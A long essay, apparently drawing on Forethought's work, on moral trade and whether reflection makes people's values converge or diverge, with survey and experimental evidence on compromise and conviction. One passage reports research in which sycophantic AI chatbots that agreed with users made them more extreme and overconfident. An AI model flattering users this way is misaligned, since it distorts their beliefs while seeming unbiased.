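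Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* includes a simple model in which all the resources in space are auctioned. Most bidders are "easygoers" with diminishing returns, who want only the Milky Way and its neighbours. A few want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, and a few rivals have linear values incompatible with that goal. The easygoers leave the distant galaxies to these two small groups. If each group contains 1 person in 10,000, each gets about half of those galaxies. But if reflection turned 1 percent of people into rivals and changed nothing else, the people who wanted flourishing would get only about 1 percent of those galaxies.

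### Goals that everyone shares but nobody puts first

People with linear values may still gain a great deal from trade if they share some weaker values. Forethought's public goods essay gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a little. Suppose a galaxy of simulations is worth 1,000 points to its owner, and a galaxy of civilisations is worth 1 point to every person. If everyone acts alone, they each choose simulations and get 1,000 points, but if they all agree to create civilisations, they each get 1,000,000.

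Paul Christiano calls the flourishing civilisations a "moral public good", something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. The people in this example only have to share a goal, even if they care about it a thousand times less than their own projects. They don't have to doubt their values or find a clever hybrid. But the agreement needs enough people. With only 500, it would be worth 500 points to each, and they would do better alone.

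The prisoner's dilemma returns here on a much larger scale. A person who keeps her galaxy for herself while everyone else keeps the agreement scores 1,000,999, so she gains 999 points by cheating. Contracts don't easily solve this. If the deal takes effect only when all million people sign, everyone has a reason to sign, but one stubborn or confused person can stop it. If it needs only 90 percent, each person can hope that it will succeed without her. If she thinks it probably will, she should sign only if there is more than about a 1 in 900 chance that hers will be the deciding signature.

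Advanced technology might also let people cheat by changing their own values. Someone who expected such a contract could alter her mind so that she no longer cared about the shared goal. The organisers would leave her out because she had no reason to sign, and she would keep her galaxy while others paid for the goal. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. Forethought suspects that the problem may have no voluntary solution, and for now prefers governments that tax people and spend the money on goals they vote for. Taxes would solve the free-rider problem, but some people would have to pay for things they don't value.

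The essay also describes a form of cooperation that would need no enforcement. If the universe is large enough to contain huge numbers of people who reason alike, one of them might take her own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Funding a shared goal would then give her evidence that many others are probably funding it too. This would motivate only people who accept a disputed theory of rational choice, under which you should favour actions that indicate others will do what you want.

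The gains from trade also depend on how people's values work. Many people today seem to spend a fixed share of their money on moral causes, however much good it would do. They wouldn't spend more even if an agreement made each dollar a million times more effective. Others might prefer to cooperate with fewer people. For example, a nationalist who cares 100 times more about her country than about flourishing in general would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people on Earth.

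Deals of this kind require people to agree about some things and disagree about others. If reflection brought everyone to the same values, they would fund their shared goals without a deal, and if it left them with no goals in common, they would have nothing to fund together. Two people can be certain of very different priorities and still have a lot to gain from a deal, as long as each cares, even weakly, about something the other also values.

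## Does moral reflection make people more certain and move them further apart?

The landowners in the earlier example split into ecologists and welfarists because the example was set up that way. Real people who thought hard about their values might all become ecologists, or never make up their minds. The argument that reflection endangers compromise works only if reflection both makes people surer of their views and leads them to different views, and either can happen without the other.

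| | People end up with the same view | People end up with different views |
|---|---|---|
| Still unsure | They lean the same way and have little to bargain over | Their own doubts still give them a reason to make room for each other |
| Certain | They have no moral opponents | They have lost that reason and need another one |

Only people who are certain of different views fit the argument.

How likely reflection is to leave people certain and opposed depends on what they find out when they reflect. Suppose two friends are each torn equally between the same two moral views, and reflection will remove all their doubts. If morality has one right answer and reflection reveals it, they will always end up agreeing. But if each finds out only what she herself would value, and one friend's result is no guide to the other's, they will end up certain and opposed half the time. If they started out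 torn equally between ten views, that would rise to 90 percent. Nobody could tell from their opinions before reflection which situation they are in.

### Why people who start together might separate

If the two walkers in Forethought's comparison leave the same spot in directions five degrees apart, they will be less than a metre apart after ten metres, but about 14 kilometres apart after a hundred miles. Forethought describes moral reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which each new argument or experience can move a person's views in any direction.

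The comparison supports divergence only if nothing draws the walkers back together. Suppose two people start at the same point on a line and each takes steps of one unit, forwards or backwards at random. In some cases there is a landmark at the starting point, and before every step each walker moves a small fraction of the way back to it. The table shows the typical gap between them (the root mean square).

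| Steps taken | No landmark | Landmark closes 1 percent of the distance | Landmark closes 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10 | 3.2 |

If nothing pulls people towards the same moral conclusions, the gap between their views keeps growing as they reflect. Even a weak pull eventually stops the gap from growing, however long they reflect. So whether such a pull exists matters more than how much people reflect.

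Forethought thinks that much of people's current moral agreement is temporary. People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but often because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want can both support a hospital. If technology let them design whole lives, the first might choose unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might consider close to worthless.

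People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy. After intense pressure from the US government, its president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Someone who no longer needed her neighbours' approval or trade might come to disagree with them more. Future technology could also let people alter their minds directly, or take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities.

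In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar worry from the debate about advanced AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by goals that didn't closely match human values would contain almost nothing of worth. Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to differences between humans. People with different goals can act alike in ordinary life but very differently if they pursue those goals to the limit. Classical utilitarians want the most happiness possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would cure a painful disease today, but with unlimited power a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might end all sentient life to prevent suffering.

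Most moral theories grew out of the same familiar cases, such as stealing and charity, so they agree about those cases and may agree about little else. Carlsmith, borrowing from the writer Scott Alexander, compares them to trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. On part of the network, all the trains go the same way, so it doesn't matter which one you catch. Further on, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

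Carlsmith also notes that someone with a false belief about the world will make predictions that fail, but if there are no moral facts, nothing similar corrects someone whose values drift as she reflects. She could settle on any of many consistent sets of values. People differ less from each other than from an AI, but Carlsmith questions whether they are similar enough to converge. He calls the assumption that they would a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

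The assumption that people would diverge is also an empirical hypothesis, and Carlsmith doesn't commit to it. He says he could question every step of the reasoning, and he thinks a great many people would create a far better future than an AI with an arbitrary goal. The reasoning is also about people who gain complete control and pursue a single goal as hard as possible. Two people with limited power might hold values that differ just as much and rarely notice the difference.

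### How many questions would people have to agree on?

Forethought's main argument that reflection will move people's moral views apart assumes anti-realism, the view that there are no objective moral facts. If anti-realism is true, the best standard a person has may be what she would value after reflecting in the way she prefers. Forethought argues that this standard leaves too many questions open for people to answer them all the same way.

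Two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to decide what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has had yet. People who aren't utilitarians have more to decide. They need to work out what makes a life go well, what else, if anything, matters, and how to trade these things against one another. If some goods have diminishing returns, they also need to work out how quickly the returns diminish.

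People may reflect in different ways. When an intuition conflicts with a simple theory, one person might give up the intuition, while another might give up the theory. People also differ in how far they are willing to move from their initial opinions.

Small chances of disagreement add up. Suppose there are 20 open questions, and the answers are independent of each other:

| Chance that two people agree on each question | Chance that they agree on all 20 |
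|---|---|
| 50 percent | about 1 in a million |
| 90 percent | 12 percent |
| 99 percent | 82 percent |

In reality the answers probably aren't independent. Two people who answer the first ten questions alike probably think in similar ways, so they are more likely to agree on the rest. But full agreement would still be hard to reach unless something guided people to the same answers.

People may not need to agree on everything. Two utilitarians with different theories of happiness can vote for the same health policy and give to the same charities. Their disagreement matters a great deal only if they are deciding how to use vast resources and each thinks that a slightly wrong use would waste most of them. Forethought believes humanity may eventually face this situation, because it thinks only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available.

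### Reasons to expect agreement

Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If they are right, and careful thought tends to uncover those facts, then reflection should tend to lead people to the same views. Forethought accepts that convergence is more likely if realism is true, but doubts that realism would be enough to produce it, because the true morality might be demanding and seem very strange to most people.

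What would happen then depends on how moral belief is connected to motivation. Philosophers called internalists think that anyone who believes an action is wrong has at least some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people might prefer not to learn the moral truth, just as some would rather not hear a lecture on how much they should give to charity. Externalists think a person can believe an action is wrong and not care. If they are right, everyone could accept the same morality and still not follow it. Moral uncertainty and moral disagreement would be gone, but people would still conflict over what they wanted for themselves.

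Even if there are no moral facts, people might agree much more if they made fewer mistakes. Two people who argue about legalising euthanasia may want the same things but expect different consequences. Others may have made reasoning errors that they would admit once someone pointed them out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they are barely able to do philosophy at all. If moral disputes persist because human brains are bad at philosophy, advanced AI could help settle many of them.

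Forethought expects AI to expand people's capacity for reflection enormously, but it gives several reasons why this might not bring their views closer together. People with the right facts and no errors in their reasoning could still start from different values. They could also restrict what their advisers may question, just as politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. And someone buying her partner a birthday present will probably go ahead even if she suspects that, after years of ethical reflection, she would spend the money on strangers.

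This reluctance makes convergence less likely, but it also weakens the argument that reflection endangers compromise. People who don't reflect, or who ignore the results, keep the doubts they have now. The danger comes more from people who reflect within limits. An environmentalist who asks her advisers only how to be a better environmentalist could become surer of her cause without finding out whether she has good reason to support it.

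History offers some evidence of convergence. Over the last few centuries, many societies have rejected slavery and come to accept democracy and greater equality for women. World Values Survey research has found that societies tend to move from traditional to more secular values as they industrialise. Forethought thinks this is weak evidence that reflection leads to agreement, because other causes could have produced the same trend. Liberal countries might have won wars they could have lost, industrial economies might reward liberal attitudes, or countries might have adopted one another's values to trade and avoid war. Opinions also haven't improved steadily by every standard. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and farms now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year.

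### Does thinking harder remove doubt?

Reflection should make a person more certain on average, but not every time. Suppose Adele has a credence of 0.9 in her moral view and is about to study the arguments against it. She thinks there is a three in four chance that she will find them worthless and become certain, and a one in four chance that they will reduce her credence to 0.6. These figures are coherent because they average out at 0.9, her current credence. If many people were in her position, most would become certain, but a quarter would have far more doubt than before.

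The calculation also leaves out any moral view that Adele has never heard of. If she comes across a plausible new one, she has to give it some of the credence she had in the views she already knew. Finding such views is one of the main reasons to reflect. Many intelligent and decent people in the past failed to notice terrible wrongs around them, so it would be surprising if we had already thought of everything.

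Reflection can also show people that their judgements are unreliable. In 2020, professional philosophers answered a survey that included two dilemmas. In one, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Among those who gave a definite answer, 89 percent would switch the trolley when the two questions came in one order, and 78 percent when they came in the other. A philosopher who learns this has a reason to trust her own answer a little less.

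There is also a more general argument that people who are morally uncertain shouldn't expect reflection to reveal a single answer. If everyone who fully understood the possible moral views could see that the same one was right, moral realism would be true. If several views were still defensible, there would be no fact about which was correct. Someone who is seriously unsure what is right doesn't know which of these she would find, so she should also take seriously the possibility that there is no single right answer.

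A realist could reply that we can be sure a question has an answer before we know what it is. For example, we know that a very large number is either prime or not without working out which. But philosophers don't agree on what would settle most moral questions, whereas mathematicians agree on what would settle whether a number is prime. The argument suggests that a person can't be very unsure about morality and also confident that reflection would lead everyone to agree, though it doesn't refute realism.

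If moral reflection can lead to more than one endpoint, certainty depends partly on when a person commits to a view. Someone who reflects conservatively protects some of her opinions from the start, so she knows roughly where she will end up. Someone who reflects with an open mind tries to learn as much as possible before forming convictions, but at some point she has to decide which arguments to trust and how much weight to give her intuitions. If she never does, she may end up with no settled view, or with one that would have been different if she had read the same books in a different order.

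So more reflection won't necessarily make an open-minded person more certain. When she does become certain, she may have decided on a view rather than discovered one. People with different temperaments and histories will probably decide differently, which makes them more likely to end up confident and further apart. They will also decide at different times, and those who commit early can take advantage of those who still have doubts, as in the case of the two groups choosing between pure and mixed use.

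But a person who knows that she chose her values may not think that people with different values have made a mistake. A runner can devote herself to marathons without believing that weightlifters are wrong about fitness. Being certain of her own goal doesn't commit her to thinking that others should share it.

### Who people talk to

Moral reflection often involves other people, and experiments on political discussion suggest that its results depend heavily on who those people are. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) describe an experiment in which 63 people from two Colorado cities discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They talked in groups with others from their own city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Afterwards, the liberals had become more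 liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

In an earlier version of the paper, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie report that the discussions significantly widened the gap between the two cities, while the members of each group came to agree more with each other. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) note in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme and more alike, so people weren't simply saying what the rest of the group wanted to hear.

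Sunstein calls this effect group polarisation, and it has two common explanations. People in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and they may also adjust their opinions to compare well with the other members. Neither explanation depends on the arguments being good, so the two cities could have moved apart even if one of them was completely right.

A much larger experiment called America in One Room had nearly the opposite result. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). The organisers randomly assigned them to groups of about 13, each with a trained moderator. The voters read balanced briefing materials, discussed 47 policy proposals and questioned experts who disagreed with each other.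 They rated every proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend, and a control group of 844 people answered the same questions.

Democrats and Republicans were sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals, and their average ratings moved closer together on 22 of them. The table shows the gap between the two parties' averages on five proposals and across all 26.

| Proposal | Gap before | Gap after |
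|---|---|---|
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Average of all 26 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

Participants who started with a rating of 0 or 10 could only stay there or move towards the middle, so some of their movement might have happened by chance. But on all 26 proposals, the gap between these two groups shrank significantly more than it did in the control group. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats from 20 to 35.

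Sometimes both parties moved in the same direction rather than toward each other. Support for the newborn bond fell from 62 to 21 percent among Democrats and from 15 to 5 percent among Republicans, partly because participants worried about the cost. Support for rejoining a Pacific trade agreement rose from 66 to 88 percent among Democrats and from 23 to 62 percent among Republicans. These shifts fit the view that many disputes are about facts, since people can change their minds about a policy's cost or effects without changing their values.

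Sunstein (2000) had already noted that the groups at Fishkin's earlier events, in contrast to other group discussions, don't systematically polarise. He attributed this to their unusual setting, which included materials covering the competing claims on each issue. The two results are therefore compatible, since reflection may move people away from their opponents when they reflect with allies but towards them when they reflect with those opponents under careful rules.

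Both experiments measured how extreme people's opinions were, which isn't the same as how certain they were. Someone can be completely sure that a moderate policy is best, or give an extreme answer to a question she has hardly thought about. The Dallas results show that people's opinions moved closer together, but not whether people became less certain of them.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations about political topics with AI chatbots. Talking to a chatbot that agreed with them made people's opinions more extreme and made them more certain of those opinions. Talking to one that challenged them had the opposite effect on both. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased. If people also prefer agreeable AI systems when choosing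 one to help them reflect on moral questions, many could become more certain and move further apart without hearing any good arguments from the other side.

### From a weekend to a career

These experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few days. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) went back to the Dallas participants to see whether the changes had lasted. Their paper, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combines each person's answers to the 26 divisive questions into a single score from liberal to conservative. Ten months after the weekend, the scores had moved much of the way back to where they started. When they were compared with the control group's scores over the same period, the long-term effect on policy views seemed to disappear.

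A year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 percentage points among the participants, compared with about 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement. But the weekend's effect on policy views didn't last once participants returned to ordinary life and a bitter election campaign. These temporary changes are poor evidence about reflection that continues for years, because people could then revisit the arguments whenever they began to forget them.

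Professional philosophers have spent much longer thinking. In 2020, 1,785 of them, or 23 percent of those invited, completed the survey with the trolley questions. It also asked about three broad theories of ethics, which were consequentialism, deontology (which emphasises duties and rights) and virtue ethics (which starts from good character). Philosophers could choose more than one, and 37 percent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32 percent deontology and 31 percent consequentialism.

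Some of them had answered the same question in 2009, so comparing their answers shows how the views of a group of experts changed over 11 years. The table counts only philosophers who chose a single theory.

| Theory | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 29 percent | 24 percent |
| Deontology | 23 percent | 21 percent |
| Virtue ethics | 16 percent | 19 percent |
| Another answer, or more than one | 32 percent | 37 percent |

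The group moved no closer to agreeing on one theory. The rise in other answers may not reflect growing doubt, because the 2020 survey made it easier to choose several theories at once. The totals could also hide changes that cancelled out, if some people became consequentialists while others stopped being so. Philosophers may be unusually slow to converge, since they can build a career on defending a position that few others hold.

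Philosophers agree much more about some practical questions. About 82 percent think abortion is permissible in the first three months of an ordinary pregnancy, and 75 percent think capital punishment is impermissible. Reflection might have led philosophers with different theories to the same conclusions, as Forethought's comparison with the first ten metres of a walk would suggest. But philosophers also lean left, with 53 percent favouring socialism and 30 percent capitalism, so their agreement may come more from their politics than from their philosophy.

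The survey can't show how reflection affected anyone's views, because people who become philosophers may already differ from everyone else. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, for example, 78 percent of those who took a side believed in God, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Studying religion may have persuaded some of them, but believers are probably also more likely to choose the subject.

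Philosophers who specialise in normative ethics are still split almost evenly on whether eating meat is wrong, the question that divides Victoria and Paul. About 49 percent of them think it is wrong in ordinary circumstances, compared with 45 percent of philosophers overall. However, 70 percent of the philosophers asked also thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Anyone who accepts this can be sure of her own answer and still regard her opponents as reasonable, as Rawls thought toleration required.

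## Do people with firmer moral convictions compromise less?

Psychologists and political scientists have studied whether people with firm views will make deals with opponents they think are wrong. Few of the studies measure credence. They usually measure how strongly people feel about an issue, or how far they treat it as a matter of right and wrong, which psychologists call moral conviction. Someone can be certain that a new tunnel will cost too much without having any moral conviction about tunnels, and can see abortion as a matter of basic right and wrong while admitting that her view might be mistaken. The studies are therefore evidence about the effects of reflection only if reflection produces something like conviction.

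### An offer to redirect political donations

During the 2024 US election year, Pelc offered 2,244 Americans a hypothetical deal like Rebecca and Christopher's. Respondents imagined that they had $100 to give to a political cause and met Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposing cause. Under the deal, both would instead give their money to a charity the respondent liked, such as a children's hospital or an animal shelter. Half the respondents considered a deal between a Democrat and a Republican, and 86.2 percent of them accepted. The other half considered a deal between a supporter and an opponent of abortion rights, and 73 percent accepted. Pelc assigned the issues at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the two groups of respondents.

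People with stronger stances were less likely to accept the deal, but this is only a correlation. Pelc reports that their average support was 6.48 out of 10, compared with 7.16 among people with weaker stances. These scores must come from a separate question about whether the world would be better off if the respondent and Taylor made the deal, because the question about accepting it offered only "agree", "reject" and "don't know". The gap is small compared with how much people varied within each group. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the weaker stance would give the higher score only about 57 percent of the time (assuming scores follow a bell curve).

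Pelc then tried to make the deal less appealing. The second survey ran from 1 to 4 November 2024, just before the presidential election, and included 2,139 people, all Democrats or Republicans. The money would go to public parks, which Pelc thought few people would feel strongly about. About 83 percent of respondents still accepted the deal.

| Respondent | Accepted with a moderate opponent | Accepted with a strongly committed opponent |
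|---|---|---|
| Moderate partisan | 89% | 87% |
| Strong partisan | 77% | 79% |

Pelc described the opponent at random as either moderate or strongly committed, and the description made no significant difference. In Pelc's model, a committed opponent gives up more by not donating, so the deal should look better. But people may also dislike dealing with committed opponents, and Pelc suggests that the two effects cancelled out. Respondents may also have paid little attention to a brief description of a stranger.

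The difference between moderate and strong partisans is another correlation. It may matter more than it seems, because both people must accept a deal. If strong partisans were paired at random and each had a 79 percent chance of accepting, 62 percent of pairs would reach a deal. Among moderates, each with an 89 percent chance, 79 percent of pairs would. A website could avoid many of these failed deals by matching only people who had already accepted.

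In the first survey, Pelc asked everyone, including those who had accepted, for their main reason to think twice about the deal.

| Main concern | Party politics | Reproductive rights |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side uses donations more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| People shouldn't make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
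| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Pelc concludes that practical worries matter more than moral ones. That is clearly true for party politics, where people chose the two practical concerns more than twice as often as the two moral ones. It is less clear for reproductive rights, where the totals were 37 percent for the practical concerns and 29 percent for the moral ones. The share who felt they would be betraying their beliefs was also three times as high for reproductive rights as for party politics.

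These high acceptance rates come from a fairly easy test. Nobody gave up real money, and neither side had to concede anything on the disputed issue. An opponent of abortion could accept the deal without supporting a more permissive law. The surveys are therefore better evidence about trades like Rebecca and Christopher's than about compromises over policy like Adele and Betty's.

Pelc also tested whether a deal would make people more tolerant. Half the respondents in the second survey answered questions about the other party after hearing that their opponent had agreed to the trade, and the other half answered them before. Those who had heard about the agreement seemed slightly more tolerant, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, a later version of the paper, suggests that moral trade may reduce polarisation by fostering political tolerance,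 but the draft's results give that idea only weak support.

### What moral conviction adds to a strong opinion

Pelc's measure of a strong stance doesn't separate people who think an issue is moral from people who just have a strong preference. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research that does. Researchers typically ask people to rate, on a five-point scale, how much their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs. They don't decide in advance which issues are moral, because people disagree about that. One person may see abortion as a question of right and wrong, while another may simply want protection against an unwanted pregnancy.

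People with stronger moral convictions about an issue are less tolerant of those who disagree. They prefer more social distance from them and, in experiments, sit further away from them. They are also more likely to see their own view as an objective fact, with a correlation of 0.50 across 21 issues.

Conviction also seems to change how people judge procedures. In one experiment, a group had to decide how to divide a donation to a charity, and only some participants had a say. The charity's aims either matched or opposed each participant's position on abortion. Among participants with strong moral convictions about abortion, the charity's aims affected how fair they thought the decision was, but having a say did not. Andersen argues that people have a principled reason to accept democratic decisions they oppose. Even if that argument is sound, this result suggests that the people with the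 strongest convictions may be the least likely to act on it.

Strong convictions may also make people less reliable partners. Skitka and colleagues describe research in which people tolerated lying and even violence for ends they thought morally right. In another experiment, participants read about a legal decision and then filled in a questionnaire with a borrowed pen. They were more likely to steal the pen if the decision violated their moral convictions. This result gives some support to the many people in Pelc's survey who worried that Taylor might not keep the deal, though stealing a pen is very different from breaking a treaty.

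The political scientist Timothy Ryan has done the most direct research on compromise. In *No Compromise* (2017), he found that people with moralised attitudes opposed compromises, punished politicians who made them and gave up material gains. In one study, 217 students and 472 online workers gave their views on five issues, including same-sex marriage and Social Security, the US public pension scheme. They then rated a possible compromise on each. Approval was 12 to 15 percent of the scale lower among people with the strongest moral conviction than among those with none, even after Ryan accounted for how extreme their opinions were and how much they cared about the issue. Extreme opinions made a somewhat larger difference, of 19 to 20 percent, while how much an issue affected people personally made almost no difference.

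One possible explanation is that some people are stubborn about every issue. *The roots of intolerance and opposition to compromise* argues that absolutist thinking is partly a general trait of this kind. Ryan's method largely rules out this explanation for his results, because he compared each person's answers across the five issues and found that the same person tended to dislike compromise more on the issues she moralised more. But Ryan didn't assign anyone a conviction, so something else, such as anger about an issue, could have increased both her conviction and her dislike of compromise.

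Ryan also asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between two imaginary candidates for Congress who shared their general position on Social Security. One candidate was willing to negotiate over a policy that the other rejected outright. People with stronger moral convictions about Social Security were less keen on the negotiator. Social Security is usually seen as an economic issue, so people can moralise economic disputes too.

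### Turning down money

The same people could then receive a few dollars, but only if a group they probably disliked also received a donation. For opponents of Social Security cuts, that group was the conservative Tea Party Patriots. For supporters, it was the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, which strongly opposed the cuts. For people without a preference, one of the two groups was chosen at random.

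| Money for the participant | Money for the group | Chose this when the group was conservative | Chose this when the group was progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 65% | 44% |
| $1 | $0.50 | 5% | 10% |
| $2 | $2 | 7% | 11% |
| $3 | $3.50 | 2% | 3% |
| $4 | $5 | 21% | 32% |

Turning down the last offer can be rational, since someone who thinks the group does real harm might gladly give up $4 to keep it from getting $5. The second offer is harder to refuse on those grounds, because a participant could take the $1, give it to an organisation on her own side, and leave her cause 50 cents ahead of its opponents. Few people chose this offer. Perhaps they didn't think of donating the money, or it wasn't worth the trouble for such a small sum, or they didn't want to help the group on any terms. People with stronger moral convictions were more likely to turn down money, but the relationship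 was only borderline statistically significant.

Bargaining games give a better idea of how often conviction prevents a deal. In *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations*, Delton, DeScioli and Ryan (2020) paired people who disagreed about political issues and had them bargain as if they were legislators. Participants earned money only if they reached a deal, and earned more if their opponent conceded more. People with stronger moral convictions bargained more aggressively. In The Conversation's *The shutdown took so long to end*, the researchers report that 72 percent of pairs reached a deal over road tolls, which few people saw as a moral issue, compared with 60 percent over funding for stem cell research.

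We can't tell from the 12-point gap how much conviction alone reduces agreement, because the two issues differ in other ways too. But most pairs reached a deal even over stem cells, where moral feelings were strong. *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* also found that liberals and conservatives moralised different issues to very different degrees. That leaves room for trades across issues unless, as Pelc fears, party loyalty turns every issue into a moral one for both sides.

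### When a better offer makes things worse

If a car has a broken air conditioner, the seller can lower the price until the buyer agrees. This approach may fail with what psychologists call sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary benefits. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues called exchanging a sacred value for such benefits a taboo trade-off.

In an experiment that Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he chose to save the boy. When he instead had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time. The researchers called this second kind of choice a tragic trade-off, because it sets one sacred value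 against another. People seem to object to even thinking about putting a price on something sacred, so a leader could lose her supporters' trust just by considering an offer.

Half the people in Pelc's first survey read a short explanation of how members of the US Congress trade votes on bills. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept the one in the survey. The effect appeared among people who cared more about duties than results. The estimate for the others was close to zero, but it was too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size. Pelc thinks the comparison may have reminded people of their dislike for taboo trade-offs, but they may also have reacted this way because they dislike Congress.

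In experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and their colleagues showed Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required participants to give up something that many of them considered sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions: the basic deal, the same deal with an added material benefit such as money, or the same deal with the other side also giving up one of its own sacred claims, at least symbolically.

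Among people who considered the issue sacred, adding a material benefit to an offer increased anger and support for violent opposition. Both decreased when the other side made a concession on its own sacred values, even though the concession had little or no material worth. Because the researchers assigned the offers at random, the differences in reaction can be attributed to the offers themselves. The results don't show how the participants would have voted on a real treaty.

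These results suggest that the form of a moral trade matters as well as its size. Someone with sacred values may accept an exchange in which both sides make a moral sacrifice but reject a payment that would do more for her cause. In a model that counts only gains, by contrast, a large enough payment should always work. Wealth may therefore be less useful for buying concessions from people with strong convictions than bargaining theory implies.

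### Can people become more or less willing to compromise?

Most of the evidence that conviction reduces compromise is correlational. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* comes closer to showing a causal link. Its three experiments, with 4,756 Americans, tested moral and nonmoral arguments against new technologies, such as hiring algorithms. Both kinds of argument persuaded people, but the moral ones also strengthened their moral convictions and made them less willing to compromise, while the nonmoral ones weakened their moral convictions.

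Two people can reach the same opinion by different arguments, and one may find compromise harder than the other. Someone who thinks about a policy mainly in terms of its costs and benefits may become surer of her opinion but moralise it less. If she thinks about whether the policy violates someone's rights, she may moralise her opinion more.

People can also become more tolerant without changing their minds about an issue. Esade's *How moral philosophy can explain political polarization* describes research in which both liberals and conservatives read about moral relativism, the view that right and wrong can depend on context. Afterwards, they were less supportive of banning practices they opposed. A relativist can be sure of her own values and still see less reason to impose them on others.

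Moral arguments may also help when people use them to make their opponents' case. *Moral perspective-taking can reduce polarization around climate policy in the United States* (Hurst and Hurst, 2026) reports four online experiments on divisive topics such as fracking bans. Participants wrote moral arguments against their own position, and this could moderate their views. This kind of reflection could make people less extreme without making them care less about morality. But people with more moderate views won't necessarily offer their opponents more, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about compromise.

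Research on intellectual humility, which means recognising that your beliefs might be wrong, comes closest to testing whether doubt makes people more tolerant. In 2017, the psychologist Mark Leary and his colleagues reported that intellectually humbler people were less certain of their religious beliefs and less likely to judge others by their religious beliefs. They were also less likely to call politicians flip-floppers for changing their positions. These are correlations, and humbler people may also be kinder or more curious.

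In a 2018 experiment, Tenelle Porter and Karina Schumann encouraged some participants to think of intelligence as something people can develop. This made the participants humbler about what they knew, and the humbler participants were more open to learning about opposing views. The result supports part of the argument that doubt helps opponents get along. But listening is much easier than giving up money or accepting a worse policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether humility would also make people concede more.

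### Is conviction what reflection produces?

The confidence people gain from careful reflection probably differs from the conviction in these studies. Skitka and colleagues distinguish moral conviction from certainty, and report that measures of attitude strength sometimes predict the opposite of what moral conviction predicts. Emotions also predict later changes in conviction more reliably than judgements about harm do. Someone who becomes confident by comparing arguments may therefore not develop the anger that often comes with moral conviction.

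Being thoughtful may also weaken the effects of existing convictions. The link between conviction and intolerance is weaker when people are in a mindful state and stronger when they are doing another mental task at the same time, which suggests that the intolerance is partly automatic. A person who examines her reactions may be able to keep her conviction and still deal fairly with opponents. However, a few minutes of mindfulness in an experiment may not have the same effect as years of moral reflection.

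Pelc's surveys offer little support for the further hope that reflection would make people care more about results and so make them more willing to trade. In the first survey, people who favoured consequentialist reasoning were slightly more likely to accept the deal, but in the second this relationship disappeared.

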